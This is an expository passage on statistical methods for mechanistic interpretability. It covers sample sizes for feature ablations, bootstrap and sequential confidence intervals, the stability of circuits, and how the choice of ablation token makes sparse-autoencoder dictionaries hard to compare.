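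The formula isn't useful when positive and negative effects nearly cancel, because the CV becomes very large. In that case, it makes more sense to choose a margin in logits and use n = (1.96 × s / margin)².

Researchers rarely know the CV in advance, so they have to estimate it from a pilot. If the effects are roughly normal, the standard deviation estimated from 20 inputs is typically off by about 16%, so the calculated n can be off by about a third.

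The number of inputs needed also depends on the readout. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features, 90 of 800 answers flipped. A yes-or-no outcome that happens 11% of the time has a CV of 2.8, so the flip rate has a margin of 19%, and reducing this to 10% would take about 3,000 statements. With the same model and ablation, the loss of accuracy takes more statements to measure as precisely, because some flips corrected wrong answers. With roughly 74 flips from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, the loss has a CV of 4.5 and a margin of 31%, and reducing this to 10% would take about 7,800 statements.

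### Tokens from the same text

Many studies average over tokens, and tokens from one text are not independent. If a feature has a large effect on one mention of a topic, it will probably have a large effect on the next mention too. Let ρ be the correlation between effects in the same text and m the number of tokens from each text. The average over one text then has variance

(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

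The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the number by which dependence multiplies the required sample. With 10 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. At a CV of 1, the required sample therefore rises from 385 tokens to about 1,425, which takes 143 texts. Someone who stopped at 385 tokens and treated them as independent would report a margin of 10% when the true margin was 19%.

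Taking more tokens from each text does little to reduce the number of texts needed. With 100 tokens per text, the design effect is 30.7, so the researcher would need about 11,820 tokens from 119 texts. That is eight times as many tokens for 24 fewer texts. Even with unlimited tokens per text, the researcher would need at least 116 texts.

Prompts can be dependent in the same way if they share a template. Wilam (2026) deals with this in *Calibrated concept profiles*, which measures how strongly neurons respond to programming constructs such as a for loop. The study reads activations without ablating anything, but the sampling problem is the same. Each construct has eight "cores", or structurally different ways of using it, and a generator surrounds each core with varying names and code. Generating a second set of prompts from the same cores shows how much the surroundings matter, but not how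 much the choice of cores matters. To account for that choice, Wilam resamples whole cores when computing an interval. Adding prompts cannot make up for having only eight cores per construct.

### Rare features

A researcher can average the effect of a usually inactive feature over all inputs or only over those where it fires. If the feature fires on a share p of inputs and has an average effect μ on those, its average effect over all inputs is p × μ, as with Munigety's name features.

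Rarity affects the sample size differently for the two averages. For the average over firing texts, the formula gives the number of firing texts needed, which is 97 for a CV of 0.5 and a margin of 10%. If the feature fires on one text in a thousand, finding 97 takes about 97,000 texts on average. Being 95% sure of finding that many takes about 114,000.

The average over all texts takes more, because the zeros add to the variance. Its CV follows from the CV within firing texts:

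(CV over all texts)² = (1 + CV²)/p − 1

| Share of texts where the feature fires | Texts for the firing-only average | Texts for the average over all texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 970 | 4,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,700 | 47,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97,000 | 480,000 |

Both columns use a CV of 0.5 within firing texts and a margin of 10%. The second average is harder to estimate because it also depends on how often the feature fires in the sample. In 97,000 texts, the expected number of firing texts is 97, but the actual number can differ by about 20% in either direction by chance.

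Only texts on which the feature fires need a second run with the ablation, so an estimate takes less computation than running every text twice. Every row of the table requires fewer than 500 ablated runs. The researcher can also measure p and μ separately. Estimating p from a million texts and μ from 97 firing texts gives their product a margin of error of about 12%. The firing texts must be selected at random, because choosing those with the highest activations would make the edits, and probably the effects, larger than usual.

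A large corpus can therefore contain very little evidence about a particular feature. Cho and colleagues used about 524,000 tokens, but they kept any feature active at five or more positions. With a CV of 1 and five independent positions, the margin is 124% of the average. If all five positions were in one text, the margin would be wider. Their layer averages are more reliable because they pool many features, but a comparison between two rare features could be mostly noise.

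### How variable are real effects?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) provide the best published measurements of this variability in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They studied edges, which are connections between a model's components, rather than dictionary features. For each prompt and edge in GPT-2 small, they replaced the edge's value with its value on an altered prompt and measured the exact change in the readout. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, a CV of about 0.5.

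The paper is inconsistent about which task the value of 0.5 comes from. The main text names indirect object identification, but the caption of the corresponding figure names Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to continue a date range with a later year. An appendix shows a similar plot for indirect object identification, and the list of limitations says the exact measurements covered both tasks. The value therefore probably holds roughly for both, but both use prompts of a fixed type.

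The effects of dictionary features may well vary more than those of edges. Every edge carries some value on every prompt, while a feature's activation can range from zero to a high value, and the size of the edit changes with it. A CV of 0.5 is an optimistic starting point for features, and it applies only if the researcher averages over inputs where the feature fires.

Measuring effects exactly takes a lot of computation because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and testing each takes two runs per prompt. Researchers often use gradient-based attribution patching instead, which estimates the effects of all edges at once. Méloux and colleagues found that these estimates often had a CV above 1. By the formula, such estimates need at least four times as many prompts as exact effects with a CV of 0.5, but they still take much less computation overall. Extra prompts reduce only the random part of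 the error. If the gradient consistently overestimates an edge's effect, the average will remain too high regardless of the number of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues describe the gradient scores as having more noise than signal. This is true of a single prompt. A high CV makes estimates from small samples unreliable, but a large sample can still give a precise one. With a CV of 1 and 400 independent prompts, the standard error is only 5% of the average.

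### From effects to lists of important components

Averages can be fairly precise and still produce unstable rankings. Suppose two features have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.05 logits, each with a CV of 0.5, and their effects are unrelated across inputs. With 97 inputs, each average has a margin of error of about 10%, but the weaker feature ranks first about a quarter of the time. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 570 inputs.

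Méloux and colleagues measured this kind of instability in circuits made of edges. They scored the edges with a more careful gradient method, which averages the gradient at several points between the normal and altered prompts, and kept those with the highest scores. They then repeated the procedure on different data and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

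They varied the data in three ways. Bootstrap resampling draws a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. These are the average overlaps between circuits, with subject–verb agreement as the third task:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
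|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
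| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Published average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of 20 edges each share about 14 edges at an overlap of 0.561 and about 18 at 0.790. The averages are not quite comparable because the last one leaves out the agreement task. On the five combinations that all three methods cover, they are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement is less impressive than it looks because the circuit found with the standard settings has only one edge.

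Bootstrapping gave the least stable circuits, which is odd because bootstrap samples should, in theory, vary about as much as new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. Something else probably differed, such as the size of the datasets. The circuits also differed in accuracy, which supports this explanation. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, while those from new datasets disagreed on only 15%. The figure of 0.561 is therefore good evidence that this procedure can be unstable, but we can't reliably tell from it how much of the instability comes from having too few prompts.

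A few borderline edges could account for much of it, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Some of these circuits have only about seven edges. If two seven-edge circuits share five edges, their overlap is 0.56.

Results can also disagree because of the variant of the method used, which more data would not fix. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants on the same Greater-Than data in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how they patched the model and how they estimated and averaged the scores. One variant's circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical of the seven. Size explains part of this, since one circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, which limited the overlap to at most 0.36. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs, so similar performance does not mean that two methods have found the same components.

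### When is a small probe set enough?

In other experiments, doubling a modest sample barely changes the estimate. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied how models that take images and text track which object is where. They copied activations from one image's run into another's and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one that fitted the second image. This method, activation patching, averages paired differences over inputs, as ablation does.

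Doubling the number of image pairs from 50 to 100 changed the measured effect by a median of 0.010. The effect is a difference between two probabilities, so it can range from −1 to 1. The comparison covered 132 combinations of experiment, model, setting and direction, using the layer with the largest effect in each. Of the 119 combinations that could be tested, five changed significantly at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about six.

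Part of this stability comes from the comparison itself. When the 100 pairs include the original 50, the average changes by only half the difference between the original pairs' average and the new pairs' average. A test on 50 pairs can also easily miss a moderate difference.

The changes behind this median differ greatly between experiments. When Cui and colleagues patched the last token in Gemma-3-4b, the median change was 0.003. When they patched only the image tokens that covered the objects, it was 0.061, and one combination changed by 0.234. If these changes are ordinary sampling noise, they imply a standard deviation across pairs of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 for the last-token patch and 0.5 to 0.9 for the object patch. With 100 pairs, the margin would be below 0.01 for the last token and between 0.10 and 0.18 for the objects. This is probably because the last-token patch changes the answer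 in nearly the same way on every pair, while the object patch works on only some pairs.

A small probe set is enough when the effect is nearly uniform across the inputs of interest. It can also be enough when the researcher only needs to show that the effect is not zero. An 80% chance of showing this requires about (2.8 × CV)² inputs, which is 8 at a CV of 1 and 71 at a CV of 3, plus a few to allow for the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation, s. Ten inputs may be enough to show that a feature has an effect, but showing that its effect is 10% larger than another feature's takes hundreds.

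### Bootstrap intervals

The standard-error formula covers simple averages. For a median or a ratio of two averages, researchers often use a bootstrap interval instead:

1. Draw n inputs from the probe set with replacement.
2. Calculate the median, ratio or other statistic on this sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times and sort the results.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95%.

Cui and colleagues repeated the draw 2,000 times. More repetitions make the interval's endpoints more stable but add no information about the model. If several tokens come from the same text, the researcher has to draw whole texts, because drawing single tokens would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

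The method also does badly with very small samples. For an average over five inputs, this kind of bootstrap interval is typically only about 60% as wide as it should be.

Rare features cause a more serious failure. If a feature never fires in 1,000 texts, its measured effect is zero in every resample, and the bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 0. But a feature that fires in one text per thousand has a 37% chance of never firing in such a sample. The sample shows only, with 95% confidence, that the feature fires in fewer than about 0.3% of texts.

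### Limits on the p-value

Some tests cannot give a significant result below a certain number of inputs, however large the effect. One is the signed-rank test, which ranks the effects by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, works out its limits for ablations in small networks with seven or eight internal neurons. The evidence is strongest when the effects on all B inputs are in the tested direction. If there is no real effect, this happens with probability 2^−B, so the one-sided p-value cannot be lower. Meeting a threshold of 0.01 therefore takes at least seven inputs.

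Testing many components raises this minimum. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests k, so the minimum becomes

B ≥ log₂(k / threshold)

Bleher tests up to 56 pairs of neurons, which requires at least 13 inputs. A dictionary with 16,384 features would require at least 21. These minimums are enough only if the effect is perfectly consistent. If half of the effects are large and the other half are zero, Bleher calculates that the test needs about 70 inputs instead of 13 for an even chance of detecting them.

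That calculation applies to a version of the test that checks whether the typical effect exceeds a small margin. This version cannot detect an effect present on fewer than about 29% of inputs, however many inputs are used, because the typical effect is then close to zero. A sparse feature would nearly always fail the test on general text, so the researcher should test it on texts where it fires.

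Dropping the margin creates the opposite problem. The test then depends only on whether the nonzero effects share a sign, so with enough data almost any tiny effect becomes significant. In Bleher's networks, dropping the margin increased the number of relationships detected for every set of inputs, and for two of the eight sets the number was still growing between 256 and 512 inputs. With a margin of 0.01 standard deviations, the results stopped changing at 128 inputs.

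A comparison with random controls has its own floor. Suppose a researcher ablates a chosen set of features and K random control sets, and b of the controls have an effect at least as large. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (K + 1)

With K control sets, p cannot be lower than 1/(K + 1), even if no control comes close. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 control sets, reaching 0.01 takes 99, and reaching a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.05 across 16,384 features takes 327,679. Using more probe inputs helps estimate each control's effect more precisely, but it does not lower this minimum. With a single control set, the minimum is 0.5. A test across inputs could still give a tiny p-value in that case, but it would show only that the chosen features differ from that one control.

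### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The sample-size formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance, but people often check the results as they come in and stop once the interval excludes zero. If a feature has no effect and someone tests it at the 5% level after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 inputs, the chance of a false positive in at least one of the five tests is about 14%. Stopping after finding 97 firing texts is harmless, because that count does not depend on the effects.

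Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the researcher looks. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version is the average so far plus or minus

b_n = √[log(2/δ_n) / (2n)], with δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here log is the natural logarithm and δ is the total allowed chance of error, for example 0.05. The look after n inputs gets a small share δ_n of δ, and the shares for all possible looks add up to δ. Allowing for all these looks makes the interval wider. After 2,000 inputs, b_n is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with n fixed in advance.

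A second version is much narrower when scores vary little. For every possible value of the true average, it places imaginary bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever grows to 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. The interval contains the values for which the money never grows that much.

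To certify that an average score is at least some threshold, Asiaee's algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Fix the distributions of inputs and interventions, the score, the threshold and the allowed chance of error.
2. Draw an input and an intervention, run the model and calculate the score.
3. Update the confidence interval.
4. If its lower end has reached the threshold, stop and certify the claim. If the budget has run out, stop without certifying it. Otherwise return to step 2.

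Asiaee applied this to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The score is the share of the normal logit difference that returns after restoring the circuit's attention heads in a run on an altered prompt. These are the numbers of samples that the betting method needed:

| Circuit | Estimated recovery | To certify at least 0.90 | To certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
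| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The simpler method needed 1,875 samples to certify 0.90 for the 13-head circuit and could not certify 0.95 within 2,000 samples. The seven-head circuit needed the most samples at 0.95 because its recovery barely exceeds that threshold.

Asiaee also tested the guarantee on a small image classifier, checking the interval after every 10 samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. In 500 repetitions, the 95% betting interval contained the true average 96.6% of the time. The simpler interval always contained the true average, which confirms that this interval is wider than necessary.

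The method also lets a researcher sample more of the interventions that seem likely to reveal failures. To keep the target the same, the researcher weights each score by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the actual sampling. This did not save samples in Asiaee's main comparison. Certifying a high score took a median of 1,217 samples with ordinary random sampling and 3,800 with sampling that adapted to past failures. Even showing that a poor explanation fell below a threshold took a median of 88 samples with random sampling and 118 with adaptive sampling.

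These guarantees require a score with fixed limits. Logit changes have no such limits, unlike flip rates, so Asiaee's recovery score counts anything below 0% as 0% and anything above 100% as 100%. This clipping reduces the influence of the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found on a few prompts, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. If a restored circuit gives 60% recovery on half the prompts and 140% on the other half, the average is 100% without clipping and 80% with it, and testing more prompts would not remove the difference.

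## Does a larger probe set make results comparable?

A larger probe set reduces sampling error, but it can't make two studies agree if they are estimating different quantities. Suppose the true mean effect is 0.30 logits in one set-up and 0.40 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. With 50 inputs each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is ±0.20, so the two results look compatible. With 800 inputs each, the margin shrinks to ±0.05 and the difference becomes clear.

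Targets can differ in ways that papers don't mention, such as the token at which the researcher ablates the feature. When that token differs, a larger probe set can even widen the difference in results.

### The token where a feature fires hardest

A feature is usually active at many tokens in a probe set. In six dictionaries that Google released for Gemma-2-2B, Noël found that a typical feature was active at 103 tokens of his test text, though this number ranged from 31 to 367 across dictionaries. Researchers who want one number per feature often ablate it where its activation is highest. This is a natural choice, but they rarely report it. Noël overstates how common it is when he calls it near-universal, because Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where a feature was active, and Guo and colleagues ablated at all positions but the first.

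The difficulty is that activations come from the dictionary, so the choice of token does too. Here is an invented feature that two dictionaries, A and B, both contain:

| Token | Activation in A | Activation in B | Drop in logit when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 39 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 35 | 36 | 0.40 |

For simplicity, the drop at each token is the same with either dictionary. At the token where it activates most strongly in each dictionary, the feature has an effect of 0.90 in A and 0.20 in B, so it seems to matter more than four times as much in A. If more text adds a fourth token, with activations of 43 in A and 41 in B and a drop of 0.10, that token becomes the strongest activation in A but not in B. A's result then falls to 0.10 while B's stays at 0.20, so the feature now seems to matter twice as much in B.

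The token where a feature activates most strongly can keep changing as the probe set grows, whereas an average over tokens would stabilize. Added text might contain a token with a higher activation, and two dictionaries with slightly different activations can rank the same tokens differently. The researcher also still measures only one token per feature, however much text was searched to find it.

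### Six dictionaries from one starting point

To separate the effect of the token from real differences between dictionaries, Noël needed several dictionaries in which feature number 500, say, meant the same thing. That doesn't happen by default. Paulo and Belrose had found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting values share only about 30% of their features. Noël therefore trained six dictionaries from identical starting values, each on the same 12 million tokens, and varied one choice at a time:

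- One dictionary had ordinary settings.
- Two had feature directions held close to their starting values, one more tightly than the other.
- One had a learning rate ten times lower.
- One allowed 41 active features per token instead of 82.
- One saw the training text in a different order.

He did this for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, at layer 12 of 26 in both. He then sampled 240 features that were active in all six dictionaries and zero-ablated each at up to six tokens per dictionary. He measured the KL divergence of the next-token distribution at the ablated token. He repeated the comparison on three amounts of text, with 96, 384 and 1,536 sequences of 512 tokens (about 49,000, 197,000 and 786,000 tokens).

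This is how often two of the six dictionaries had the same top token for a feature:

| Sequences | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| 384 | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| 1,536 | 10.0% | 9.4% |

On Gemma-2-2B with 384 sequences, the dictionaries gave the same token 13.9% of the time, about four times the 3.5% expected from choosing randomly among the tokens where each feature fires. That is still very low, because effects published for the same feature in different papers are supposed to describe the same thing. Using sixteen times as much text lowered the agreement on both models.

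### How much of the disagreement comes from the token?

Different tokens need not give different effects, so Noël also split the variance of the measured effects into parts:

effect = overall average + feature + dictionary + feature × dictionary + token

The "feature" part measures how much a feature's effect typically differs from the others'. The "dictionary" part measures how much one dictionary gives larger effects for all features. The "feature × dictionary" part, called an interaction, is what remains when one feature matters more in one dictionary and another feature matters more in a second. A reader would normally take a large interaction to mean that which features are important depends on the dictionary.

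Noël estimated the interaction twice. First he measured each dictionary at its own top tokens. Then he chose one set of tokens for each feature and measured all six dictionaries there. To choose them, he took the lowest of the six activations at each candidate token and kept the tokens where this lowest value was highest, so that the feature was active in every dictionary. With 384 sequences, the interaction made up these shares of the variance:

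| Model | Features compared | Own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Both columns use the same features, so the drop comes from the change of tokens. Over the full sample, the shares were 18.4% and 24.8% when features were measured on their own tokens, but many of those features lacked enough shared tokens for the second measurement. The estimation method can give a small negative variance, which Noël sets to zero, so the 0.0% doesn't mean the share is exactly zero.

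The rule for choosing shared tokens could have exaggerated this result, since it favours tokens on which the dictionaries agree. Noël tested a second rule that started from every dictionary's own top tokens, kept those where the feature was active in all six, and ranked them by average activation. The interaction was again 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B, but it was 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B, so about half of the original reduction on that model depended on the rule. The evidence that the token explains nearly all of the interaction is therefore strong for Gemma-2-2B and moderate for Gemma-3-1B.

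### Would the ranking survive another dictionary?

Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 to ask how far a score depends on the person being tested and how far on the conditions of the test. Noël uses its main statistic, the generalizability coefficient, in this form:

coefficient = v_feature / (v_feature + v_interaction + v_token / n)

Each v is one of the variances above. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and equals the correlation to expect between the effects of the same features measured with two different dictionaries. (Noël describes it as a squared correlation, which is right for the correlation between one measurement and the features' true averages.)

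He also describes n as the number of dictionaries. His experiment has six dictionaries and six tokens per feature, so n is 6 either way. But the formula fits better if n is the number of tokens, because averaging over several dictionaries would also shrink the interaction, which the formula does not reduce.

An invented set of variances shows what happens as n grows:

| | Own tokens | Shared tokens |
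|---|---|---|
| Variance between features | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Feature × dictionary | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance between tokens | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coefficient, 1 token per feature | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Coefficient, 6 tokens | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Coefficient, 60 tokens | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Coefficient, unlimited tokens | 0.75 | 0.97 |

With six tokens, for example, the coefficient for own tokens is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.60. It takes 60 own tokens to match the 0.73 that six shared tokens give, and no number of own tokens brings the coefficient above 0.75, because increasing n shrinks only the last term of the formula.

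In Noël's data with 384 sequences, sharing the tokens raised the coefficient from 0.738 to 0.869 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.634 to 0.767 on Gemma-3-1B. A smaller interaction mathematically raises the coefficient, so these increases are not separate evidence.

When each dictionary kept its own tokens, sixteen times as much text did not make the rankings much more reproducible on either model. At 96, 384 and 1,536 sequences, the coefficient was 0.433, 0.492 and 0.469 on Gemma-2-2B, and 0.320, 0.350 and 0.291 on Gemma-3-1B. These values are lower than 0.738 and 0.634, apparently because they cover the full sample of features.

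The benefit of sharing tokens grew with the amount of text, from 0.082 to 0.186 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.046 to 0.362 on Gemma-3-1B. Part of this growth occurs because more text gives more features enough shared tokens to enter the comparison, and the added features are those whose top tokens vary most. When Noël kept the features fixed, the benefit rose only to 0.110 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.176 on Gemma-3-1B. He claims only that the problem doesn't disappear at larger scale, which the data support.

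### Most of the variance lies between tokens

In a run on Gemma-2-2B with 96 sequences, where each dictionary was measured at its own tokens, Noël found that features accounted for 16.9% of the variance, dictionaries for 3.2% and the interaction between them for 12.5%. The remaining 67.4% was variation between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary, so the result depended more on the token at which a feature was ablated than on which feature it was.

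By the formula above, these shares give a coefficient of 0.17 with one token per feature and 0.42 with six. With unlimited tokens it would be only 0.57, if the interaction stayed the same.

The 67.4% token share comes from this earlier run on 200 features, as Noël's appendix shows, although his main text attributes it to the later comparison of 93 features. The coefficients for those 93 features imply a token share of a little under half, so 67.4% should not be treated as a constant. The 93 features had to be active at shared tokens in all six dictionaries, which probably makes them more consistent than average.

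Noël tried to predict the variation between tokens from each token's position in the text, the feature's activation and that activation's rank among the measured tokens. Together, these explained 0.5% of the variation, so they don't provide a simple correction.

### Findings that vanished with more text

Testing on more text did expose mistakes. Noël withdrew five claims during the project and rejected two further explanations before they reached a draft. The explanations that held up at 96 sequences were statistically significant and consistent across subsets of the data, but they failed at 384. Their significance showed only that the results were stable for the tokens in one small corpus, which is a good reason to repeat a result on a larger and different body of text before believing it.

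One withdrawn claim needed a remedy other than a larger probe set. An early version of the paper concluded that causal importance is not a property of a feature, because features' effects varied so much between dictionaries. That version measured each dictionary at its own tokens, and the conclusion no longer held when the dictionaries were measured at shared tokens.

Noël also describes a mistake that anyone comparing probe sets of different sizes could make. He drew his sample from the features that were active in every dictionary, and that list changed slightly between runs. He once compared two corpora whose samples shared only 7 of 240 features as a result, so a difference between features looked like an effect of corpus size. He now rejects any comparison in which fewer than 80% of the features match.

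### Do released dictionaries show the same problem?

Noël trained his dictionaries on 12 million tokens, whereas Google trained its dictionaries on billions, so the disagreement could have come from undertraining. To check, he compared all 15 pairs of the six dictionaries Google released for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which differ in size and sparsity. Features have no common numbering across these dictionaries, so he matched them by the similarity of their directions and accepted a match only if each feature was the other's closest counterpart.

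Agreement on the top token ranged from 30% to 48% across pairs. It rose with the similarity of the matched features, from about 11% at cosine similarities of 0.50–0.60 to 52–60% at similarities above 0.90. Even near-duplicate features had different top tokens at least 40% of the time.

This confirms the problem in dictionaries that people use, but also suggests that the controlled experiment exaggerates it. The released dictionaries agreed two to three times as often as Noël's six did, although he argues that his results understate the usual disagreement because his dictionaries are more alike than any that researchers would normally compare. Some of the difference is due to the matching, which leaves out features without a counterpart. Longer training could explain the rest.

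Noël did not test whether shared tokens help on released dictionaries, because his variance split requires the same feature in every dictionary. Matching near-duplicate features across dictionaries would allow an approximate test. So far, the evidence that shared tokens help comes from twelve small dictionaries for two models in the same family.

Using shared tokens also leaves out many features. Only 55% of the sampled features on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B were active in all six dictionaries at a common token. The excluded features tend to be those whose top tokens vary most, which are also the ones shared tokens would help most. On Gemma-3-1B, the interaction was 32.3% for features that qualified only with 1,536 sequences and 10.6% for those that already qualified with 96. The published interaction with own tokens is therefore probably too low for features in general.

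### Ablating or reading at one fixed token

Fixing the position in advance, for example at the last token of every prompt, keeps the choice of position from depending on the dictionary, but it can miss a feature altogether. Guo and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B that a statistical method had selected for eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. They used gradients to estimate how much zero-ablating each feature at every position except the first would change the log-probability of the right answer.

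In 548 combinations of feature and task, the estimated effect was above a small threshold. In 213 of these (39%), the feature was never active at the final token, so ablating it only at that token would give an effect of exactly zero, however many prompts were used.

Some of the 213 effects may be too small to matter, because the threshold was only 0.001 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. The effects were also estimated from gradients. When Guo and colleagues carried out the ablations, the estimates had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was above 0.94 for GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 for the Gemma models. The finding that features act from earlier tokens is secure, but the sizes of their effects are less certain.

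In the same paper, Guo and colleagues show why averaging activations over positions cannot replace averaging effects. They fitted linear probes to predict the answer's log-probability from a feature's activation, then used the probes to predict the result of ablating the feature. With final-token activations, ablation left the prediction unchanged for 9% to 53% of features, depending on the model. Averaging the activations over the prompt reduced this to at most 2%. But the gradient estimates were typically only 6% to 30% as large as the predictions from averaged activations, and they had the opposite sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

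One source of error is that an ablation's effect depends on how active the feature is and how sensitive the output is to it at the same moment. Up to a sign, for small edits,

average effect = average activation × average sensitivity + covariance of the two

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on half the prompts, where each unit of activation changes the output by 0.1, and an activation of 0 on the other half, where changing it has no effect on the output. The average effect is 0.5, while the product of the average activation and the average effect per unit is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The remaining 0.25 is the covariance between the two. In the study, this covariance term was larger than the product for 17% of the selected features in Llama and 52% in GPT-2, with the Gemma models in between.

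The token at which a researcher measures the effect also matters. In Gemma-2-2B, Noël found that the KL divergence three tokens after the ablated token was 38% of the divergence at that token for ablations at layer 5, 36% at layer 12, 8% at layer 19 and 2% at layer 24. The results of studies that measure the effect at different distances would therefore differ most for late layers, whatever the size of their probe sets.

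### Can benchmarks tell dictionaries apart?

Benchmarks for whole dictionaries pool many features and inputs, which ought to make them more reliable than a single feature's effect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this for SAEBench, the standard collection. Two of its scores rely on ablation, though they measure damage to linear probes and not to the language model's output:

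- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains linear probes for related classes, such as four professions. It ablates the N features that most affect one of them and subtracts the average damage to the others from the damage to that one.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a linear probe on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as profession and gender. It ablates the N features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

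Chanin first ran each benchmark five times on the same released dictionary, changing only the random seed. For TPP with 50 features, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. With one run each, two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, so the better one would need nearly twice the other's score. By Chanin's formula, five runs each would reduce the required difference to about 0.03.

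Testing on more inputs cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Chanin checked whether scores tracked dictionary quality by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how well each of 35 trained dictionaries had recovered them. TPP scores with 10 features had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). The correlation for SCR was +0.65 with 10 features and −0.64 with 500, so with 500, better dictionaries tended to score worse. Even with 10 features, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real model, TPP scores with 50 or more features fell as training went on.

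The artificial data may not resemble a language model closely enough to show whether the score is reliable on one. The correlation for SCR with 10 features ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often and how strongly the artificial features fired. That instability is still a reason not to trust the score on a real model, where nobody knows which case applies.

He also asked whether the benchmarks could separate similar dictionaries. He trained four variants that differed in one setting, each with three different seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores varied clearly more between variants than chance would produce, and four of these measured reconstruction quality. On nine scores, including SCR with 10 features, a different variant won with each seed. If the four variants were equally good, this would happen 38% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 independent scores.

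One comparison favours larger and more varied data. The standard test of how well a few features can classify text uses 5 datasets, while a newer version uses 113 and tunes its linear probes more carefully. With one feature per probe, the newer test's scores had a coefficient of variation of 0.2% between seeds, against 1.2% for the standard test. The newer test also separated dictionaries better than any other score except reconstruction measures. The additional datasets and the more careful tuning may both have contributed to these results.

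### Shared tokens, averages or distributions?

Using shared tokens is the most direct way to make dictionaries comparable, and the only one Noël tested. It requires access to all the dictionaries at once. If another group publishes a seventh dictionary, the feature may be inactive at the chosen tokens, and the researcher would then have to choose new tokens and measure all seven dictionaries again. Shared tokens make two dictionaries' numbers comparable, but effects still vary between tokens, so a feature's effect at six selected tokens may be a poor guide to its effect elsewhere.

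A feature's average effect over all the tokens where it is active, in a stated kind of text, doesn't depend on the size of the probe set. A random sample of those tokens is enough to estimate it.

Two dictionaries can still differ in where the feature counts as active. Suppose ablating a feature lowers a logit by 0.50 at 30 tokens where it is strongly active, and by 0.05 at 330 tokens where it is weakly active. A sparse dictionary that registers only the strong cases gives an average of 0.50, while a denser one that registers all 360 gives 0.09. Noël suggests weighting each token by the feature's activation. If the activation is 20 in the strong cases and 2 in the weak ones, the denser dictionary's average rises to 0.26, still about half the sparse one's. Averaging over all tokens in the text, with zeros where the feature is inactive, would reverse the difference and make the denser dictionary's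 average about twice the sparse one's, because it also includes the effects in the weak cases.

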